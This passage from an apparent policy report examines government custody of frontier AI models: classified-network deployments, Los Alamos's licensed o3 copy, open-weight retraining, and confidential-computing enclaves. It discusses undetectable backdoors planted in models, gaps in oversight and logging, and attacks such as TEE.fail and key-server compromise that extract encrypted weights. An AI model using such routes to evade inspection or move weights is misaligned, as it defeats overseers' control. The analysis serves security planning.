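By then the department depended heavily on one supplier. Contractors such as Palantir had built Claude so deeply into defence work that removing it could take months, according to a Defense One report cited in Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026). Even if the weights are interchangeable in principle, rebuilding the prompts, permissions and connections around them takes time.

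On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". It said the agreements would help users combine data, understand situations and make decisions in combat, intelligence and office work. It also said it would build its systems in a way that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier.

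The eight companies do different jobs. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's xAI earlier in the year, develop models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run clouds, and NVIDIA makes the processors on which most models run. Reflection is a start-up that makes what the German broadcaster DW calls "powerful open-source AI". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC open-source models were a new effort for the department and gave it another option besides the proprietary companies. An agency can keep using an open model it has downloaded even if relations with the developer break down.

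The agreements do not show whether the companies' services are already working on classified networks. The department said the companies "will provide resources" for deployment on Secret and more highly classified systems, but it gave no dates and did not name the models. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies already had authorization for classified networks, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) also reported that it was unclear how the department would use the tools. A few weeks earlier, GenAI.mil still handled only unclassified work.

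Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the expansion was "long overdue". Kahn said that much of the Pentagon's work is filling in rigid forms and preparing briefing papers, and that people who handle secrets should have the same help with it as everyone else. Kahn added that a choice of models would teach users about their weaknesses, because when two models give conflicting answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. Officials would need time to put the same question to more than one model to get this benefit.

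### Who looks for faults and misuse

The main objection to this arrangement is that it keeps the people who know the model best from seeing its faults. On a commercial service, a provider may hear about the same fault from many customers and work out the cause. On a classified network, one analyst may notice that the model confuses two date formats in shipping records, correct the answer by hand and not report it. To tell the provider, somebody has to describe the fault without revealing anything classified. The provider will probably still learn of faults that Claude Gov shares with the commercial version, but it may not learn of those that come from Claude Gov's special training or appear only with classified material.

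Misuse is even harder for a provider to discover, and asking about it can be held against the provider. On 3 January 2026, American forces used Claude, through Palantir's platform, in an operation against Venezuela. *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic executives reportedly expressed concern to Palantir, which passed it on to the government. Anthropic denied objecting to the operation. Michael's March memorandum held it against the company that its leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. A provider that cannot see into the network must rely on its partners for information, and Anthropic's experience may discourage other companies from asking for it.

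Supporters reply that the government can do this checking itself, and in some respects better. Its staff can read the prompts. They can also find out where a dataset came from and whether a commander reviewed an answer before acting on it, facts that Amodei said a classifier lacks. Contractors can help with technical faults. Arize AI, one of the companies German profiled, sells tools that monitor retrieval systems and the agents built on them for errors and invented answers. The department's inspector general and the armed services and intelligence committees in Congress already have authority to investigate classified programmes.

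Some evidence supports this reply when it comes to faults, because the government tests each Claude model before use. But tests before deployment can only sample the situations that users will later create. The department's case against Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with confidence in testing. Michael had warned of hidden biases and backdoors in Claude, but the court noted that the department's records did not explain why its tests would fail to find them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, so if its testers cannot rule out hidden faults in Claude, they cannot rule them out in the eight companies' models either.

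There is less evidence about misuse. According to the court, a government lawyer said at a hearing in March 2026 that the department was auditing whether Anthropic could change its products without the department's consent. The audit did not cover how officials used those products. The department also planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff, which OpenAI expected to be a forum for "ongoing dialogue" on privacy and national security. OpenAI's description of the group includes no power to inspect classified systems. Kahn wanted the department to train users against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, but DefenseScoop pointed out that the May announcement did not mention such training.

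Overseers also need records. German reports that secure retrieval systems often delete questions and answers at the end of a session to protect the secrets in them. Unless the host keeps a separate log, an inspector cannot review those exchanges later. An inspector could use Claude Gov's risk scores to decide which prompts to examine first, but it is not publicly known whether anyone in the government reviews the scores.

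## The case for government-owned computers and a government-held copy

In a classified cloud, the provider cannot read the prompts, but a company still owns the machines. That company can raise its price, put another customer first or decline to renew the contract. Some officials and scientists therefore want the government to own the computers and keep its own copy of the weights, at least for work that must continue without interruption. An agency that rents a model needs the provider, the cloud company or both to keep serving it. If the agency has the weights on its own machines, it can keep working even if either company closes its account.

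In *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025), Pruet, who directed the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared AI to oil and food. He said countries that can afford their own AI will develop it because "you can't have somebody else control your AI". Pruet also made a scientific argument. After the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission paid for facilities that no university could afford, such as the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, and he thinks large AI computers are the modern equivalent. The laboratory's Venado supercomputer has about 2,500 AI processors, while a typical university might have 50 or 100. If only companies own machines of that size, they decide what research other people can do on them.

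Pruet argues that the government should own some of the computers but still get its best models from industry. The companies are so far ahead, and spend so much, that working with them is "the only possible path".

Price is a weaker argument for ownership. A provider usually charges for each token, so an agency's bill rises with use and the provider sets the rate. An owned computer costs nearly the same whether it is busy or idle. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), one machine can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the average life of a machine at Los Alamos has fallen from five or six years to between three and five. A $200 million machine that lasts four years costs $50 million a year, not counting electricity, cooling or staff. That may be good value for a laboratory whose scientists use it day and night, but few agencies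 have that much work for it.

### Venado

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs and still works on nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built the Venado supercomputer there in 2024 with NVIDIA chips. It has 2,560 Grace Hopper "superchips", which each join a conventional processor to a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most of an AI model's arithmetic. Another 920 superchips contain only conventional processors, which suit older scientific programs.

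A model's weights have to fit in memory close to the GPUs. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, the model it supplied, but a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least ten Grace Hopper chips, since each chip has roughly 100 gigabytes of its fastest memory. The laboratory might use sixteen chips per copy to leave room for users' prompts. Venado could then run 160 copies at once, each answering many people. A laboratory can therefore run a large model on a small part of such a machine and keep the rest for other work.

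OpenAI announced the arrangement on 30 January 2025 in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, saying it would work with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model". These are reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Vox reported that an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory that May with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. Scientists first used the model for a wide range of research. In August the laboratory moved Venado to a classified network, where researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share it.

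Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) gave plutonium ageing and protection against biological threats as examples of the work. Teresa Robbins, then the NNSA's acting head, said the agency was using its computing power for AI that helps analyse diagnostic data, plan experiments and run its facilities. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the laboratories rely on simulation and on records of more than 1,000 earlier tests. Gary Grider, the director of high-performance computing, told Vox that scientists can give a simulated weapon any "disease" they choose and run its explosion in a thousand variations.

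Separate physics programs simulate those explosions. o3 probably helps scientists write the programs, choose which simulations to run and make sense of the results. Users type questions at their desks much as they would to ChatGPT. Demand was overwhelming from the start, and Grider was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Los Alamos has since reported that use grew in the first year.

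However, the move to the classified network cut off a number of unclassified research projects, and Pruet had said the laboratory wanted to expand university researchers' access to Venado. A cloud company can spread its customers over many data centres, but Los Alamos had only one such machine and had to choose who would use it. It plans two successors, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science.

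### Who controls the Los Alamos copy

The briefcases are the best-known detail about custody of the weights, but there is little public information about what happened after they arrived. When OpenAI and the laboratory announced the deployment, they did not explain who holds the keys to the stored files, whether the laboratory may make a spare copy or retrain the model, when the licence ends, or what happens to the weights then. A laboratory that has to delete its copy when a licence expires is less independent than one that can keep it indefinitely, even though both have the files on their own disks today.

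OpenAI also seems to have kept some say over the work. It wrote that it would support the nuclear security programme "with careful and selective review of use cases", and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety. It did not specify who reviews the use cases or whether OpenAI can reject one. If OpenAI can, the government needs a company's consent for some of the most sensitive work on its own computer.

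The published terms are also unclear about newer models. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a December 2025 memorandum under which OpenAI and the department exchange information and may negotiate further agreements for particular projects. OpenAI confirmed that its reasoning models were on Venado but gave no schedule for replacing them.

Meanwhile, customers of OpenAI's hosted service got newer models. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that government users could get GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise by August 2026. A month later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, called a "generational leap" (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026). Los Alamos may have replaced o3 by now. Its report of growing use refers to "super intelligence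 models", but the laboratory now uses "super intelligence" as a general heading for its AI news, so the phrase does not identify a version.

The weapons laboratories also still use company-hosted services. The national laboratories were already using OpenAI's models regularly before the Venado deployment, and Anthropic announced that Livermore had expanded its subscription to Claude for Enterprise. For unclassified work, scientists can use a newer model on a company's servers if they accept that the company may change or withdraw it.

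### A licensed copy or an open one

An agency can avoid many of these licensing questions by downloading an open-weight model. It still has to check the files and carry them across the air gap, but it does not have to negotiate for them. OpenAI licensed o3 to Los Alamos, and in August 2025 it also published smaller open-weight models, called gpt-oss, under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify them. The larger of these fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

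| | Licensed closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Making more copies | Only if the contract allows it | Usually free, under the developer's public licence |
| Inspecting the weights | Possible if the agency holds the keys and the contract allows it | Anyone can do it |
| Retraining | Needs the provider's permission | The agency can do it alone |
| Fixing faults | The provider's engineers may help | The agency relies on its own staff or hires a contractor |
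| After a break with the developer | The agency may lose the right to use its copy, and gets no successor | The agency keeps its copy and can adopt another developer's model |
| Capability on delivery | Can match the best available | Usually somewhat behind |

An agency that has a model's weights can run as many tests as its computers allow, record the model's internal activity while it processes a document, and repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model. But the weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them how the model will behave. The agency might still miss a fault that someone planted during training, especially if the developer has kept the training data private. American agencies have particular reason to worry about planted faults because Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, make many of the strongest open models. The War Department's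 May 2026 agreements with NVIDIA, which publishes its own open models, and with the start-up Reflection may give it American alternatives.

Retraining is more useful, and it rarely requires an agency to alter every weight. In a common method, low-rank adaptation, engineers freeze the original weights and train a small correction to them. A model stores many of its weights in large square matrices. If a matrix *W* has *d* rows and *d* columns, the engineers replace it with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns, and *r* is much smaller than *d*. They then train 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*². With *d* = 8,000 and *r* = 16, that is 256,000 numbers instead of 64 million, or 0.4 per cent. A team can do this on a few machines in a secure room, whereas training the original model took a whole data centre.

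To help the analyst with the port report, the agency could retrain the small model that turns passages into numbers, so that stories using the port's old name get similar numbers to those using the new one. That would make the lookup error described earlier less likely. The agency could also train the main model to follow its reporting format. If the training examples came from Secret files, the agency would have to treat the resulting correction as Secret too, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. The correction also works only with the model the engineers trained it on, so they have to repeat the work whenever they change models.

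The main objection to open models is that they are less capable, though the best ones trail the best closed models by months rather than years. That gap probably matters little to an analyst sorting newspaper stories about ships, but it could matter a lot to a team looking for flaws in an enemy's software, where a slightly better model may find flaws that a weaker one misses.

But a licensed model also gets older after installation. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so any laboratory still using it in December 2026 has a model about twenty months old, and a recent open model would very likely be better at most tasks. A licensed copy keeps its advantage only if the provider replaces it often enough to stay ahead of open models, and the public terms for Venado contain no promise to do so. An agency could protect itself by keeping a tested open model ready alongside the licensed one.

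### Other governments

Pruet named Britain, China, France and the United Arab Emirates as countries that want their own "sovereign" AI, but people use that word for quite different arrangements. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, called the cloud a sovereign-compute push, although two companies will run it. Under a plan announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 would build a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The Emirati government could cut off the electricity or seize the machines, but it would not get a usable copy of OpenAI's weights if OpenAI kept them encrypted and held the keys.

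Switzerland has gone further towards public ownership. Researchers at its public universities and national supercomputing centre trained an open model called Apertus on Alps, the centre's own machine, and published it in September 2025 with details of the training data. No company can withdraw Apertus, but its larger version has only 70 billion parameters and was not close to the best models of the time, so it is not an example of a frontier model on government computers.

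Britain already has the hardware to run its own copy of a frontier model. Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Grace Hopper chips, more than twice as many as Venado. A state with a machine like that could run even the largest open models, but to run a closed one it would have to persuade a provider, usually an American company, to hand over the weights. The American government might also want a say in that decision. Most countries can therefore hold only open models without asking a foreign company, so the gap between open and closed models matters more to them than to Los Alamos.

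### What still comes from companies

Los Alamos owns more of the system around its copy of the model than almost any other user does, but it depends on companies for nearly everything it will need next. The last column of the table below gives a rough estimate of how long the lab could keep operating if a supplier refused to deal with it.

| Need | Who supplies it | When a refusal would hurt |
|---|---|---|
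| New chips | NVIDIA, in machines that HPE builds | When Venado wears out, three to five years after installation |
| Repairs | Mostly the same two companies | Within months, as parts fail and spares run out |
| New models | OpenAI, or the developer of an open model | Within months, as the old model falls behind |
| Expert staff | The contractor that runs the laboratory; OpenAI for advice on its own model | Slowly for routine work, at once for a fault that only OpenAI understands |

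The dependence on chips will continue, because HPE will also build Mission and Vision with NVIDIA's next generation of processors. Vox reported in April 2026 that the laboratory planned to start using the two computers that summer. In July, however, NNSA (2026) said that only a first server would arrive that summer, for testing, and that it expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028. In the meantime, Venado has to run the classified work. It was the world's 19th-fastest computer in August 2025 and the 22nd-fastest by the time of Vox's report.

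The government has some influence as a customer. Los Alamos helped NVIDIA design the new processors, and Galen Shipman, the laboratory's chief architect for advanced systems, said that concentrating on "unmet needs" such as faster access to memory had made the processors much better at the laboratory's hardest work. The Energy Department can also buy from a competitor. Lux, the first supercomputer in the department's Genesis Mission, an effort to apply AI to science, uses AMD chips at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee (Amir 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). A second supplier protects the department against a dispute with NVIDIA, but not against a disruption in Taiwan, where both companies have most of their advanced chips made.

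The government may only partly own a computer in its own laboratory, and may not be able to use it as it likes. When the department announced Lux in October 2025, it described a partnership in which it would house the machine, companies would provide the equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. Burt (2026) reported in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that the Genesis Mission has since grown into a $5 billion programme. That would buy several more computers like Venado, but the largest AI companies each spend many times as much in a year.

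Los Alamos National Laboratory has made more progress with software. It reports that most of its computing now runs on OpenCHAMI, an open-source system for managing supercomputers. The lab's engineers can repair and change OpenCHAMI themselves, whereas they would have to wait for the vendor to fix a proprietary system.

The staff are not exactly the government's own either, because they work for Triad National Security, the contractor that manages Los Alamos for the NNSA. Triad is a partnership of two university systems and a research institute, so it has no AI model to sell. Its staff have run classified computers for decades, but they did not build o3. Aric Hagberg, who leads the laboratory's computational sciences division, told Vox that "for the very first time" on a large scale "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

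Owning the computer therefore gives Los Alamos time to replace o3 if its relationship with OpenAI broke down. Its scientists could probably keep using the model, subject to the licence, and would have months to install an open one in its place. An agency that used OpenAI's hosted service would lose the model the day OpenAI closed its account. For a weapons laboratory in the middle of a long series of simulations, the extra time could be worth the price of the machine.

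## The case for hardware that protects each side from the other

OpenAI took a risk when it sent the weights of o3 to Los Alamos, because a customer that runs a model on its own computer can usually copy it. An agency takes a similar risk when it sends questions to a provider's servers, because the people who run those servers can usually read them. Contracts and security clearances reduce both risks. Supporters of hardware enclaves want processors that would prevent a government from copying the weights on its machines and prevent a provider from reading the prompts a government sends.

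Anthropic's announcement *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* says the company wants to keep its weights secure and wants its users' trust to be "cryptographically guaranteed". In the accompanying design paper, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, each party assumes that the others would take its secrets if they could, and that an attacker may already control every machine, network and disk outside the enclave. An online essay, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, argues that one design can serve everybody, because anyone trying to steal the weights would have to defeat the same protections that guard users' questions.

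The processor still has to decrypt the data inside the enclave. Mathematicians have found ways to compute on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged these methods too slow for large AI models.

### From encrypted weights to an encrypted answer

Suppose a provider agrees to put its model in a government data centre on SIPRNet, and the analyst wants to know which of the port report's claims outsiders could have worked out. The provider first encrypts the weights on its own premises and delivers only the encrypted files. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls these files "inert" until they reach a machine that has passed the checks described below.

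The data centre's staff start a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the main processor encrypts. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The processor does not share the key with the host's operating system, so an administrator who examines the memory sees only scrambled data. The processor also turns off the debugging tools that administrators normally use to watch a program run.

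As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software being loaded. This software is a general-purpose loader that can decrypt and run a model but contains no secrets, so the provider and the agency can both read its source code. Each side should also compile the loader and compare the results. If only one side compiled it, that side could add code that leaked the other's secrets.

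The next step is attestation, in which the processor signs the measurement with a key that its maker can vouch for, and the GPU signs its own report. Anyone with the makers' certificates can check that the signatures are genuine and that the measurement matches the agreed loader. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, describes a chat system in which the user's computer checks both an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU in this way before sending any text.

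The loader then needs the key that decrypts the weights, which is held by a key server. It creates a fresh pair of encryption keys inside the enclave and includes the public key in the attestation document it sends to the server. The server checks the document, encrypts the weights' key with the loader's public key and sends it back. Only the loader has the matching private key, so nobody who intercepts the message can use it. The loader can now decrypt the weights inside the enclave. According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and does not delay individual requests.

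The analyst's software checks the attestation itself, then encrypts the prompt, which contains the question and the report, so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The host's other programs pass the encrypted prompt along. Inside the enclave, the loader decrypts the prompt and sends it over an encrypted connection to the GPU, which processes the prompt and the weights unencrypted, in memory that the host cannot read. The loader encrypts the answer, and the analyst's software decrypts it.

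If the machine were in the provider's data centre, the steps would be the same, but the enclave would mainly protect the report from the provider. The agency would have to find out where the encryption ended, because in some systems the service decrypts each prompt before forwarding it to the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that this arrangement can protect the weights while leaving the prompts readable to the company that runs the service.

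### What each party still has to trust

The analyst and the provider need to trust the host's administrators less than before, but both now depend on the chip makers. Few public specifications exist for the protection on H100-generation GPUs, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how it works from scattered sources. A government that worries about backdoors in a model has similar grounds to worry about backdoors in a chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include tampering at the manufacturer or during delivery among the risks.

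The analyst also has to trust the loader and the model. Attestation identifies the running program, but the program may have bugs, and an attacker who exploits one could read everything in the enclave. Attestation doesn't make the model's answer correct either. But if the loader also checked the weights' hash, the analyst would at least know that the answer came from the version the government's testers had approved.

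The key server is an obvious target for anyone trying to steal the provider's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the provider's administrator account at a cloud company, changes the rule about who may use the key, and decrypts the weights without touching the enclave. If the key server still accepts an old loader with a known flaw, an attacker can also run that loader, break into it and collect the key.

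Both sides also give something up. The agency's engineers could study an ordinary copy of the weights and perhaps retrain it, but they cannot do either with weights they cannot read, unless the provider builds those functions into the loader. The provider cannot check prompts for misuse if it cannot read them. It could include a classifier in the agreed software, and attestation would show that the agency had not removed it, but the provider would learn what the classifier had found only if the agency let a report out of the enclave.

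### Releasing a key behind an air gap

NVIDIA's attestation service compares each GPU's report with a list of known-good measurements, but a machine behind an air gap cannot reach that service. The agency would need a verifier inside the classified network, with its own copies of the lists and the makers' certificates. Staff would have to bring in updates by hand, including notices that a maker had withdrawn a certificate. Until they did, the verifier would keep accepting a machine whose signing key an attacker had stolen.

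The key that decrypts the weights is harder to arrange. The provider could install its own key server in the government's data centre, inside a locked cage that only the provider's cleared employees could open. It would have to keep real control of that server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if only software rules protect the key, anyone other than the model's owner who controls the key server would be technically able to decrypt the weights.

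A courier could also replace the network connection. Staff would copy the enclave's attestation document onto a disk and take it to the provider, which would check it and return the key to the weights, encrypted so that only that enclave could read it. The document contains measurements and a public key, not prompts, but security officers would still have to review it before it left a classified network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a similar precaution for especially risky models, in which the owner keeps the key server offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights.

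The courier might have to come back after every restart, because restarting would normally erase the loader's private key from memory. A research laboratory could lose a day this way, while a military headquarters could lose the model after a power cut in the middle of an operation. Officials wanted to host the model themselves to avoid this kind of dependence on the provider. A key server on the site would let the agency restart the model at once, as long as the provider had set it up to approve restarts without contacting the provider's headquarters.

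A third option is to run the key server inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this the safest place, but some enclaves have no permanent storage, so engineers would have to keep at least one enclave running all the time.

### Published designs

The best-known working systems protect consumers' data. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone to handle alone. It runs on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres, and Apple has published the servers' software for researchers to inspect. The phone encrypts its request to those servers, which discard the data after they reply.

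Google followed in 2025 with a similar system for its Gemini models. In *Private AI Compute*, Google promises that it has no access to users' data. The system's technical description says that the trusted machines run only attested software, that administrators cannot get in, and that the hardware is hardened against physical theft of data. Google asked the security firm NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. According to NCC Group (2025), the review covered the overall architecture, the AI safety modules and Google's own AI chips, but excluded the part that relies on AMD's SEV-SNP. Researchers broke SEV-SNP's protection in two attacks published that autumn.

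Apple and Google own the computers that run these services, so neither design had to hide weights from a customer. *Security Model*, from the Canadian AI company Cohere, covers a broader list of parties. It is meant to prevent the cloud company, the model's provider and Cohere itself from reading prompts or answers. Anthropic's design also covers models that run on a customer's premises.

| Design | Prompts and answers | Weights |
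|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Hidden from Apple's staff | Not the main aim |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Hidden from Google's staff | Not the main aim |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Hidden from the cloud company, the model's provider and Cohere | Not the stated goal |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Hidden from the host and the provider | Hidden from the host and the customer |
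| Red Hat | Hidden from the host and the provider | Encrypted until they reach an attested machine |

The last two rows describe what a government and a provider would both want, but they are only designs so far. Anthropic said it was still researching and building the technology. The essay on private AI clouds gave about a 70 per cent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such services by mid-2027.

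### How much slower a protected model runs

Encryption takes time, and early tests led many engineers to expect a large slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests, done for Mozilla, of two fairly small models on a rented Google Cloud machine with a single GPU. Protection reduced the smaller model's output from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second, or 15 per cent. (The paper reports 17.7 per cent because it divides the difference by the slower speed.) The wait for an answer to begin grew by 22 per cent with the smaller model and 28 per cent with the larger. Wang and colleagues advise operators to start by reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity.

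NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can do much better. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares models run with and without protection on the same machine with eight B200 GPUs.

| GPUs | Model | Test conditions | Output lost to protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 7 billion parameters | 10 requests a second | 15% |
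| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30 billion | 5 requests a second | 17% |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion | Standard software; 16 to 64 simultaneous requests | 34–39% |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 72 billion | Software modified for protected mode | Usually about 1%; 6.5% at worst |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Modified software; 32 simultaneous requests | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Modified software; 32 simultaneous requests | About 3% |

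The delay comes from communication, since the arithmetic inside the GPU hardly slows down. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction from the main processor to a protected GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test on a single B200, a model with 9 billion parameters needed 4.5 milliseconds for each round of tokens, and the software sent roughly 185 instructions per round. The extra delay was therefore about 185 × 12 microseconds, or 2.2 milliseconds, and the model lost a third of its speed. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by bundling the instructions. When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the traffic between them, and better software cannot entirely remove the delay this adds.

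The analyst's task is less favourable than those behind the headline results because it combines a long prompt with a short answer. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, answers of 256 and some optimisations turned off, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.5 per cent of its output on four GPUs. A 397-billion-parameter model, split differently across eight GPUs, lost only 1.9 per cent. Even a 14.5 per cent loss would be tolerable for an analyst comparing a report with newspaper stories.

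Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting a low number. But they publish their settings and include the bad results. They did not measure models spread across several machines or test whether the protection works. A machine with eight B200s has over 1.4 terabytes of usable GPU memory, enough for a trillion one-byte weights, so it could hold many frontier models. For larger models, VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, encrypts data across a whole rack of GPUs.

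Cloud customers have had less choice. In April 2026 NVIDIA announced the first protected Blackwell GPUs in a public cloud, as a preview on Google's service. Those were RTX PRO 6000 chips, not B200s. Speed is still a weak reason for a government to reject enclaves now.

### Physical attacks since 2025

Security is a better reason. In the autumn of 2025, three sets of findings showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection cheaply. In an attack called Battering RAM, researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and their partners used a device that cost less than 50 euros to extract sensitive data from servers with Intel and AMD protection. At about the same time, another team published WireTap, an attack that affected an older generation of Intel servers.

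TEE.fail, an attack published that October, worked on the newest machines. It required physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could assemble the equipment for under $1,000. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase and the attack takes three minutes.

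| Maker | What TEE.fail exposed | The maker's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | A key for signing attestations, taken from fully updated machines | Physical attacks of this type are outside what the product promises to stop |
| AMD | Secret signing keys inside a confidential virtual machine | No fix planned, for the same reason |
| NVIDIA | The researchers passed a GPU's attestation check while running the work unprotected | Physical security, together with protections such as Intel's, reduces the risk |

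The stolen Intel key matters most for this argument because it lets an attacker sign a false statement that an ordinary computer is a genuine enclave. A provider's key server that accepted the statement would send the computer the decryption key for the weights, and an analyst's software would likewise send it the report. The researchers could present an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, so they did not have to break into an NVIDIA GPU.

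Intel and AMD stated their positions on the day of publication. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, the same answer it gave about Battering RAM. The makers are unlikely to fix existing chips. Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change the part of the processor that encrypts memory, and Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Intel's first enclaves used stronger encryption but covered at most 256 megabytes of memory, and a server may need terabytes protected. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection against physical attacks would add significantly to the cost of ownership.

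HD Moore, a security specialist who founded runZero, found it surprising that the makers would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". That is a fair criticism of how companies market enclaves, but it overlooks a large class of attackers who work remotely. A hacker who takes over a server from another country cannot insert a device into it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better because they require access to the machine. Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers accept only particular processors in places they know to be secure, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying an attestation to a known data centre.

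Physical security cannot stop every attack, though. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation from an older generation of AMD server processors. A host that still used those chips could not rely on guards and locked doors to protect that secret.

### A government as the host

The physical attacks weaken one half of the supporters' case more than the other. When an agency sends prompts to a provider's or cloud company's data centre, its main worry is a dishonest employee or an intruder there. Locks, cameras and rules that require two people in the room make a physical attack difficult, and the enclave stops administrators from reading the prompts remotely.

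When a provider puts its weights in a government building, the guards work for the party that the provider is worried about. An intelligence agency could buy an identical server, practise on it for months and then take its time attacking the real one. Today's enclaves therefore cannot assure a provider that a determined government will be unable to copy its weights. They can still prevent a careless administrator from copying the weights, and prevent a hacker who steals only the encrypted disk from reading them. Copying the weights would also require a deliberate break-in, which officials would find hard to explain as a mistake.

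Goodin raises the possibility that a court could order a cloud company to attack enclaves in its own data centre. If American courts have that power, a European ministry that rents machines from an American company could not count on an enclave to keep its prompts from the American government.

It is unclear whether any government runs a frontier model in this way. Venado is a candidate, but OpenAI and Los Alamos have not disclosed who holds the keys to the stored weights. The nearest commercial product is Google Cloud's Gemini on NVIDIA Blackwell machines, which runs in a customer's own data centre, with or without an air gap. NVIDIA lists the public sector among the intended customers and says that its confidential computing protects their prompts. In April 2026 the cloud company Cirrascale began offering a version with eight GPUs in a single Dell appliance. *Google's Gemini can now run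 on a single air-gapped server* (2026), a news story, says in its headline that the model will "vanish when you pull the plug", which would fit a design that keeps readable weights only in working memory. A government could therefore buy such a system, but this evidence does not show that any government relies on one for classified work.

Hardware protection cannot replace classified accreditation. Agencies already send Secret data across public networks with approved encryption, but a model has to process that data in readable form. The computer that runs the model therefore handles Secret information and still needs Impact Level 6 approval. Chip makers exclude physical security from what their hardware protects and leave it to whoever runs the building, which supports this rule.

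Inside an accredited facility, an enclave can keep data from people who are cleared to be there but don't need to see it. For example, the technicians who maintain a classified cloud may have the clearances to enter the room but no reason to read a report on shipments through a foreign port. An enclave lets them replace a failed disk or restart a server without seeing the report.

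## Whether a provider can watch, change or withdraw a model in government use

An enclave limits what people can read, but a government that relies on a model also has to consider what the company that made it can do once officials are using it. Control involves four different powers, and a company can hold one without the others, although people often argue as if a provider either had control or did not.

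The provider may be able to see how officials use the model by reading their prompts or the risk scores a classifier gives those prompts. It may also be able to change a running model's weights, filters or standing instructions, or switch the model off. During training, it decides what the next version will do and what it will refuse. It can also end supply by closing an account or declining to deliver another model.

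| Power | Provider-hosted API | Classified network | Government-held copy | Hardware enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
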